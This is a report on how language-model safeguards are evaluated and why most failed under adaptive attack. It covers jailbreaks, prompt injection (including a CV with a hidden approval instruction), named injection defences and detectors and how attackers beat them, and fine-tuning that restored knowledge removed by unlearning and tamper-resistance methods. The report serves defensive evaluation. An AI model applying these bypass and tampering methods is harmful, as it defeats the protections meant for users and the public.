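# Language-model safeguards that held up under adaptive attack, and why

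## What safeguards protect against and who attacks them

A safeguard on a language model is any measure meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as malicious code or advice on making a weapon, or from taking harmful actions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. Harmful actions became a worry once developers connected models to email, files and web browsers. If an assistant can send messages for its owner, a stranger may also find a way to make it send them.

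Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to defeat it and what they can access. Their access depends on how developers build and release the model.

### How developers make a model and hand it over

A language model contains a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

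Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network predicts the text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers struggle to remove knowledge afterwards.

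Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, specialise a model in radiology, or teach a model to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than developing a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. This matters for security because people without the money to build a model can often afford to fine-tune an existing one.

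Finished models reach the public in two main ways. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send text to the model through a website, app or programming interface. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as fine-tuning services that some companies sell, which let customers change a closed model's weights without seeing them.

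A company can repair or withdraw a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

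Open-weight models are close enough in capability to closed ones for this to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind. Closed weights can also leak. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft, but a thief would have some of the most capable models without any of the protections that the company runs outside them.

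### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can add safeguards at five points, the earliest of which is the training data. A model has less chance to learn a dangerous topic if the developer leaves documents about it out of that data. After training, the developer can try to remove knowledge from the model's weights, which researchers call unlearning. Refusal training also changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline requests it could have answered and leaves the knowledge in place.

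That difference partly explains why refusals are fragile. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden capability back. If so, training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge intact, and some unlearning may do the same.

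The remaining two places are outside the model. A classifier guard is a separate detector that checks the user's prompts and the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The application is the ordinary software around both the model and the guard. It controls which tools the model can call, whose files it can open, which actions need a person's approval and which users get an account. ChatGPT is an application, and GPT-5 is one of the models OpenAI has used in it.

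### Three attackers

The first kind of attacker can only send prompts. For example, a publisher might run a chatbot about its detective novels and instruct it never to give away an ending. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks for the ending outright, but the reader may find another wording that gets it. This is a jailbreak, in which a user defeats the intentions of the system's designers. Getting a chatbot to reveal how to make a nerve agent has the same structure.

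The prompt-only attacker learns from the model's replies, including refusals. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of robustness against jailbreaks, models an attacker who reads each response, revises the prompt and tries again, and who may practise on a surrogate model that stands in for the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also considers an attacker who receives the numerical scores that the model gives to each possible next word. The attacker can use these scores to tell whether a rewording brought the model closer to answering, even when it still refuses. On a closed service, however, the company can also monitor the attacker, limit the number of attempts, close accounts and patch whatever the attacker found.

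An attacker who has the weights works under none of these limits. They can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any input or weight would shift the output. They can make as many attempts as they like, without anyone counting. They can also run the model without any detector that came with it and fine-tune away its refusal training. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards tuned out. Researchers have found that even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can accidentally undo some safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that protection against tampering can only aim to make the work sufficiently laborious. If they are right, a useful measure of an open-weight safeguard is how much work it takes to remove.

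An attacker who plants text may have no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model approves him. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text that a model reads redirect it. It works because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks the request as an instruction and the CV as material to read.

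The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who did nothing wrong. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the problem, pointed out that an application that fetches outside text lets attackers reach its users remotely. Web pages, emails, PDFs and code repositories can all carry the planted text. Writers do not use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" quite uniformly, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows that a jailbreak can be one form or goal of prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues draw a distinction that is easier to work with, in which a jailbreak is the user acting against the designer and a prompt injection is an outsider acting against the user.

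Planting text is in some ways the harder job. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest built around a simulated email assistant, a participant's email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences missed it, and the model then called a particular tool correctly. Outside a contest, the attacker may learn only whether the final action happened. David C therefore suggests treating failed tool calls in the logs as an early warning, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the text right. But an attacker who can build a copy of the application can make those failed attempts on the copy, where the defender won't see them.

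The table sets the five places against the three attackers.

| Where the safeguard sits | Attacker who only sends prompts | Attacker who has the weights | Attacker who plants text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A jailbreak finds little, because the model never learned the material | Must teach the model the material, or supply it in the prompt | Little help, since most of these attacks need no dangerous knowledge |
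| Weights (unlearning) | A jailbreak finds little while the knowledge stays suppressed | Further training may bring the knowledge back | Little help, for the same reason |
| Refusal training | Makes a working prompt harder to find | Fine-tuning removes it | Helps only if the model treats the planted text as an attack |
| Separate detector | Can block a harmful answer after a successful jailbreak | Runs the model without it | Helps only if it spots the planted text or its effects |
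| Application | Can limit attempts and close accounts | Writes a new application | Can withhold the tool or permission that the attack needs |

No safeguard in the table is strong in every column. A detector may be a closed service's best protection and still be useless if the weights leak. Tight permissions can keep a hijacked email assistant from doing damage, but they don't affect whether the model will explain a pathogen to its own user. A claim that a safeguard is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

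### Adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that a person designs with knowledge of the specific defence and revises until it works or the budget runs out. In the example of the publisher's chatbot, suppose the publisher responds to a few leaks by adding a detector that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name. The publisher then replays the prompts that worked last month and finds that they all fail. That result is accurate, but the publisher learns little from it, because a reader who knows what the detector blocks will steer the chatbot towards an answer that identifies the culprit without the name, and will keep adjusting the prompt until one gets through.

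Much published testing uses a fixed set of known attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a standard test that applies known manipulations to a set of prompts and measures how much more often a system gives a violating answer. Each trial consists of one prompt and one reply, with no memory between trials, and the test explicitly excludes adaptive interaction over several turns. This is a sensible way to compare products on equal terms, but it cannot measure how a product holds up against someone who studies it for a week.

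Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They assume, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker knows how the system works. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether a defence can fail at all, not how much computation it takes to break. One can object that real attackers have limited computing power. Nasr and colleagues grant that some real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them takes more computation than anyone has, but they would not call a defence secure on those grounds if a cluster of ordinary chips could break it in 24 hours. In practice, it is useful to know both whether a defence can fail and how much computation that takes.

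### Why researchers test on proxies

A direct test of whether a safeguard keeps weapons knowledge from an attacker would require a list of dangerous questions with correct answers. Publishing that list would do some of the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the substitute that much of the field now uses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, with 3,668 questions in the published version. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on topics such as virology, the history of bioweapons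 and the viral vectors used in gene therapy.

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between about 78% and 86%, compared with 25% for random guessing. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. When a safeguard has lowered the score, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that the reduction does not demonstrate that a hazardous capability is completely or robustly gone.

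The multiple-choice format also causes a problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore used two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and, instead of showing the choices together, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Neither version tests whether a model can interpret a laboratory image, use software tools or guide somebody through an experiment.

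The proxy is still more useful for judging safeguards than these defects suggest, because the change in score is often more informative than the score itself. If a model scores near chance after unlearning but recovers after brief fine-tuning, the knowledge was still there, and there is little reason to expect that more dangerous knowledge unlearned the same way would remain inaccessible. A score that stays low under attack supports only the weaker conclusion that the tested attacks did not restore the proxy knowledge. An attacker with more money or better data might have recovered it.

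Most published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. This report examines which ones held up, by what standard, and what in their design explains it.

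## How to decide whether a safeguard counts as unbroken

Evaluators have no agreed way to make this judgement. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, makes this complaint about biology, and it probably holds for other domains too. The closest thing to official guidance is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that attacks AI systems to test them. It sets out five steps for a developer: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan to reassess them regularly, and decide whether all this is enough.

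A reader judging a published claim of robustness has to examine the test behind it. Seven questions help, and their order matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers worthless. For example, a large prize for breaking a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard is robust if the competitors lacked access that real attackers will have.

### 1. What exactly is the claim, and for which domain?

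The publisher with the detective-novel chatbot could claim that a reader who can only send prompts will not learn who the murderer is in any of its novels. That gives a tester something specific to attempt, which a claim that the chatbot is secure would not. The AI Security Institute recommends deriving such claims from a company's existing rules. For example, a policy that forbids users to mount cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer then states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

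People can wrongly call a safeguard unbroken by generalizing from a narrow test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifier guards with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A good result there is no evidence about malware. It may not even apply to every product that uses the same model, since a company can run different safeguards for different types of customer and platforms. The GovAI report therefore recommends assessing each major deployment separately.

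### 2. What access did the attackers have?

Attackers who send prompts and attackers who hold the weights, the two groups in the previous section, also vary within each group in what they can access. Some may know exactly how the defence works, and some may see a detector's confidence score rather than only a refusal. Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the defence helps against MELON, which defends against prompt injection. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON's design and code. A developer who tests only with uninformed attackers will therefore underestimate how often someone who has read the published design can succeed.

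Serious evaluators often ask for more access than an outsider would have. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the AI Security Institute had non-public access when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including "helpful-only" versions of the models, which do not refuse, and the safety monitor's written reasoning. The institute found over a dozen vulnerabilities. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risk, asks for one version of a model as close as possible to the one customers will use and another without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It can then compare what a user would normally get with what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

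A failed attack is stronger evidence that a safeguard works if the attacker had extra access, because an attacker with less access would probably have failed too. If an attack succeeded only because the attacker could see the monitor's private reasoning, the safeguard may still stop an ordinary customer, who can't see it.

### 3. Did skilled people, as well as programs, build attacks against this defence?

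A developer learns little from replaying old prompts. Generic attack software is only somewhat better, because it isn't tailored to the defence. Researchers first learned this on image classifiers. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues collected the field's advice on testing them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which called for adaptive attacks.

Automated attacks are a weaker test of language-model defences than of image defences. Nasr and colleagues recount that algorithms needing little compute broke image defences more effectively than any person could. Against language models, the algorithms are slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and expert humans routinely beat them. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants. On the subset of cases where they compared the two approaches, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants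 collectively succeeded every time. A developer could therefore run a strong automated attack, record no breaks, and release a defence that a persistent person will get through.

A crowd of testers taken together has a much higher success rate than a typical member, because only one of them needs the right idea, so five good testers can't replace 500 varied ones. Tools also help human testers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a chatbot that declined to answer questions from experts at the AI Security Institute. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually got the answer.

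Nasr and colleagues advise academics who propose a defence to spend time attacking it by hand, and to release the code with an easy way for others to do the same. They advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system.

### 4. Who ran the attacks, and what did they gain by succeeding?

The people who built a defence know it best, and Nasr and colleagues think they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But they also have the least to gain from finding them. Even an honest team with a deadline and an attack success rate near zero can easily persuade itself that it has tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either collect the evidence or assess what the developer collected.

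Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they find, improve the incentive, but their terms affect how strong the evidence is when nobody finds a flaw. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Anthropic programme that offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques that work across a set of harmful biology questions. Participants need relevant experience, an invitation or an accepted application, and a signed non-disclosure agreement. An OpenAI bounty on GPT-5.5 had similar entry conditions, applied to one desktop product and lasted about three months. There are decent reasons for these restrictions, since winning entries are instructions for getting weapons advice. But they reduce the number of possible participants, and the public mostly hears about the results from the company. A bounty that attracted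 nobody capable would also produce no successful attacks, so a claim that a safeguard survived one should come with the number of participants, their hours and the size of the prize.

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, joint advice on programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies want these programmes to have a clearly defined scope, an internal review that deals with the first weaknesses before launch, and reports that others can easily track and reproduce. Reproducibility affects whether a safeguard counts as unbroken, because language models can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and a company that cannot repeat a tester's success may not count it. The agencies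 also warned that sorting and managing reports takes considerable work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

### 5. What counted as a break?

A tester might count any harmful answer as a break, or require harmful answers to most of a list of questions, or require them to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Depending on this choice, a safeguard can pass or fail on the same test results.

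The number of breaks depends on what counts as a break, as a test by Cunningham and colleagues clearly shows. They used eight questions, scored each answer against a checklist, and counted it as harmful if it met at least half as many items as an answer from the model without safeguards. They called a jailbreak a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions. In 569,000 queries to one of their systems, testers found five such jailbreaks but none that answered all eight questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's, so someone could truthfully report five breaks or none. When Anthropic announced an earlier bounty, it likewise defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

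A strict bar for calling a safeguard broken makes sense if an attacker needs help with every stage of a long project. If one or two good answers would be enough, or if the attacker could use several partial jailbreaks in turn, a strict bar leads to a false claim of robustness. A loose bar causes the opposite error, since it counts vague or useless answers as serious failures. Jailbreaks also often make the model less capable. In two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Comparing a jailbroken model's answers with an unguarded model's partly accounts for this loss, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might preserve more accuracy.

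Cunningham and colleagues used language models to grade answers, as many researchers do, because reading hundreds of thousands of them would take too long. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation as the systems they grade, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. That check removes attacks wrongly graded as successful. Evaluators also need to read a sample of the answers the grader passed as harmless, because any successful attacks it missed make the safeguard look more robust than it is.

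### 6. How long has the same version been exposed?

Public release exposes a safeguard to attackers whom test organisers did not think to invite. A year of public use is stronger evidence than a week of testing if the safeguard stayed the same, but safeguards on closed services usually change. A company that says its model has gone a year without a serious jailbreak may have patched several during that time, in which case no single version survived the whole year. Successful patches are evidence of good maintenance, but a reader needs the history of each version to judge the safeguard's design.

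A lack of reported breaks is also weak evidence for a safeguard when people who find flaws have nowhere to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 companies, 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Nearly a year later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Criminals have no reason to report the flaws they find, even where a channel exists.

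With an open-weight model, it is easier to establish which version was attacked, but successful attacks are more likely to go unreported because the developer has no record of someone removing a safeguard on their own hardware.

### 7. What did the safeguard cost in usefulness?

Any robustness figure should be reported with a measure of how many harmless requests the system refuses or how much ordinary ability it loses, because a chatbot can resist jailbreaks by refusing every request. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

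A detector's rates of missed attacks and false alarms must be measured at the same settings, because adjusting its threshold to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms. A developer who tests at a strict threshold and then relaxes it for customers hasn't measured the robustness of the product they use. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the prompt injections in their study looked so ordinary that the detectors could not have caught them without many more false alarms.

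An average over all traffic can also hide a problem that falls mostly on a small group of users. Most people never ask a chatbot about viruses, so a guard could refuse a large share of virologists' questions and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. For safeguards that remove knowledge from a model, the equivalent check is to test neighbouring subjects, such as general biology after knowledge about pathogens has been removed.

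### Four verdicts

With answers to these questions, a reader can put a safeguard into one of four classes.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held within its test | Skilled attackers adapted their attacks to the safeguard, with a stated access and budget, and none reached the stated success bar |
| Broken at a stated cost | An attack reached the bar, but only with a known and substantial budget or special access |
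| Broken | An attack reached the bar with access and a budget that the expected attackers readily have |
| Not yet tested | Nobody has reported an adaptive attack on it, successful or otherwise |

A safeguard counts as unbroken only if its verdict is "held within its test". One with an excellent score against a fixed list of old prompts is "not yet tested", because Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. A safeguard that withstood attack by refusing most harmless requests can still count as "held within its test" if its refusal rate is reported alongside the verdict, even though few people would want to use it.

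Whether a safeguard counts as "broken" or "broken with a stated amount of effort" depends on the attacker named in the claim. The Indian Express reports that the AI Security Institute's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. If the claim was about casual attackers, the safeguard belongs in the second category, because some of the world's best-equipped testers needed that long to get past it. If the claim was about organised criminals, the safeguard is broken. Nasr and colleagues, who set aside the attacker's resources, would call most safeguards in either category broken.

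When tests give different results, judge the safeguard by the worst result within the scope of the claim. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the classifier system with five high-risk vulnerabilities, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using substantial effort and automated tools. The system therefore counts as broken with a stated level of effort, although "substantial" is rather imprecise.

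### What zero breaks in 1,736 hours can show

The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper did better. Testers spent 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. We can use this result to calculate an upper limit on how often such attackers might succeed.

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, and that success in one hour does not depend on what happened in any other. The chance of finding none in N hours is then e^(−rN). If r is large, a clean record is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

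e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

With N = 1,736 hours, the bound is about 0.0017 per hour, or one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish those cases from a rate just under the bound.

One person working 40 hours a week would take about 14 weeks to put in 580 hours, and ten people would take about a week and a half. At the pessimistic end, then, the clean record is compatible with a small team finding a universal jailbreak within two weeks. To lower the bound to one per 10,000 hours, the developer would need about 30,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, and that much skilled labour is expensive.

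Even this modest bound assumes the hours are interchangeable, which they are not. If 35 people work for 50 hours each, the test would miss any attack that takes one person 300 hours to develop. The people are not independent samples either if they all read the same forums and try the same ideas. A more cautious analyst would count people instead of hours. If 20 people took part and all failed, the corresponding upper bound on the share of similar people who could succeed is about 14%, which is much less reassuring than one break per 580 hours.

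The bound also covers only attackers like the ones in the test. For example, the earlier system's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, which gives an upper bound of about one per 190,000 queries by the same formula. The outside experts then found universal jailbreaks. The bound didn't apply to them because they had different skills and tools from the bounty participants.

New kinds of attack are an even harder problem, because a test of any length gives no information about how well an attack works if none of the testers thought of it. A discovery rate such as one per 580 hours also stops describing the difficulty attackers face once someone publishes a working method, because others can copy it in minutes.

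### Whether any finite test is enough

Nasr and colleagues conclude that empirical evaluations "cannot prove that a defense is robust". An evaluator can only try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail to do so. They contrast this with cryptography, where researchers define security against every possible attacker with less than a certain amount of computing power. A red-team exercise tests a defence only against the attackers who take part.

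UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) reported that the AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the safeguards had improved. A reader who hears of an unbroken safeguard should therefore take seriously the possibility that the right attacker has not tried to break it yet.

People still have to decide whether to release models, and a bound helps them do it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how, introducing a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues imagine a developer who first has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. If testing everything at once is impractical,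 the developer tests the components separately and combines the results. The developer then enters the estimate into a model of how far that effort would deter real misuse, along with evidence about what the AI system can do and who might want to abuse it. The model produces an estimate of risk, which the developer compares with a threshold set in advance.

The bound can help a developer decide whether to release a model, even without a proof of robustness. Suppose 100 people a year try to get weapons advice from a model, and each gives up after 20 hours. At one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, their combined 2,000 hours would produce three or four a year on average. The developer might accept that rate if it has good evidence that the model's advice would not get any of them much closer to a weapon. But if the advice would let someone build a weapon they otherwise couldn't, three a year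 is far too many, and the developer knows that its testing cannot yet justify a release.

The weak point is the assumption that future attackers will resemble the current testers. The institute proposes measuring risk after release, through continued evaluation or a standing bounty, and strengthening the safeguards or restricting the product if the estimated risk rises too far. This is reasonable for a closed service. For an open-weight model, the developer's estimate at release has to cover everyone who will ever download the weights, including those who use attacks not yet invented.

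## Safeguards that were broken within months

Most safeguards that outside researchers have attacked have failed, often within a year of a paper that reported near-perfect results. This makes it remarkable when a safeguard survives a serious attack.

### Defences against jailbreaks and planted text

As late as March 2025, nobody had published adaptive attacks on the defences meant to protect agents (models that can call tools) from prompt injection. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) pointed out this gap in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and broke all eight defences they tested.

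Three of the eight defences were detectors that scanned the text that tools returned. One was a small model trained to recognise injections, one was a general-purpose language model that answered yes or no, and one flagged text too improbable to be ordinary writing. Four others changed what the agent read. One warned it to ignore outside commands, one put marks around outside text, one repeated the user's request after that text, and one paraphrased the text to disrupt carefully chosen wording. The remaining defence fine-tuned the agent on attacks it had already resisted.

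Zhan and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection on two small agents, using 100 test cases. With no defence, ordinary injections worked 56% of the time on the first agent and 9% on the second. Fine-tuning cut the first agent's rate to 12%. When the attackers optimised their text against each defence, they succeeded more than half the time with every combination of agent and defence tested. A trained detector caught 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

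These attackers had complete access to the agent and its defences, including the weights. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to a commercial assistant has far less access, so the defences might do better in practice.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests that weaken that argument. They tested twelve defences, including Protect AI's detector, which Zhan and colleagues had also attacked. Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time, and the only feedback they used from the detector was its verdict and confidence score.

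The attacks came from three kinds of program and from participants in the study's online competition. The first kind of program computes gradients, so it needs the model's weights, and it proved unreliable on text. The second is a language model that proposes attacks and is trained on how well they score. The third keeps the most successful attempts and uses a language model to vary them.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
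|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tried for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Puts a separate detector around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
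| Runs a hidden check on the outside text | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's own task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden checks to detect hostile outside text. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text is probably causing them.

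The earlier figures for these defences were far better than their results under adaptive attack. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on a public set of agent tasks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same kind of task. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of that set's fixed attacks. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but under adaptive attack the model did the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence.

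Nasr and colleagues explain the failures differently for each group of safeguards. The added instructions did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked. Developers who trained models to resist attacks used a fixed or weak set of them, and the models did not learn to resist others. Training had likewise helped image classifiers only when an algorithm kept optimising new attacks throughout, and then only against attacks of that kind. The openly documented detectors are small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they also struggle with new attacks. Stacking several detectors did not fix this. MELON relied on keeping its harmless request secret, but that was not enough even against uninformed attackers.

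The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These are counts, not success rates, so they do not show that MELON was the hardest to beat.

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tested, but this result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. They chose defences to cover a range of techniques, picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each, and used different benchmarks for different defences. The defences were not obscure, though, and a developer who proposes another of the same type should expect it to fail too until a test shows otherwise.

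### How researchers tried to protect open weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can modify the model directly instead of relying on prompts. In 2024, several groups tried to alter models so that such modifications would not help an attacker, or so that jailbreaks would fail because the model no longer contained the information an attacker wanted.

Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations, and unlearning methods often interfere with these. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP questions, pushes the activations towards random noise when the text concerns a dangerous topic. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, does something similar for harmful questions and answers.

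Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests point in a direction unrelated to the original, while its activations on harmless text stay roughly the same. A user who bypasses the model's refusal should then receive no coherent answer.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) works on the same activations. During training, an algorithm disturbs them in whatever way most encourages misbehaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. The hope is that this covers attacks nobody has thought of, since any new prompt also has to act through the activations. Circuit breaking and LAT were designed mainly to resist jailbreaks, not to stop someone retraining the model.

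Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was a direct attempt at that harder problem. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues first scramble the model's activations on dangerous topics, much as RMU does. They then repeatedly simulate a fine-tuning attack, measure how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training minimises

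average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λR(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after an attack, H for the harmfulness of the attacked model and R for the loss of ordinary ability. The number λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping that ability. The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, so nothing in the formula directly rewards resistance to a different one.

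### How little fine-tuning undid them

In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked the unlearning method RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. RMU had lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. They fine-tuned the model on ten examples from the material that RMU was supposed to leave alone, and the score rose to 61.6%.

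Ten unrelated examples cannot have taught the model that much about pathogens, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the activations while the model ran, which brought the score to 64.7% without retraining. They also gave a comparison model ordinary refusal training on the same topics. It scored 57.0% after the same ten-example retraining, so on this test the retraining reversed unlearning slightly more completely than it reversed refusal training.

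TAR looked stronger because its developers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the developers' own 1,000-step attacks, using the developers' code and the version of TAR the developers had asked them to use. They changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples, and ran each attack five times.

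According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and one recovered a score of about 45%. Qi and colleagues found that all three could exceed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original numbers were accurate in that they fell within the range of the new runs, but they were misleading because an attacker who fails can try again. If a defence stops an attack 70% of the time, someone who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

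Qi and colleagues also found that TAR seemed to work by making the first few steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they damaged the model. Ordinary care with the training settings avoided this. Training on harmless material alone largely restored the dangerous knowledge, as it had with RMU. A model protected with an earlier version of TAR scored near 25% on the standard test, but above 45% when the testers asked questions in its normal chat format and read its full replies.

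RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. When the test was repeated with five seeds instead of one, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates produced models almost as harmful as the undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was also enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour.

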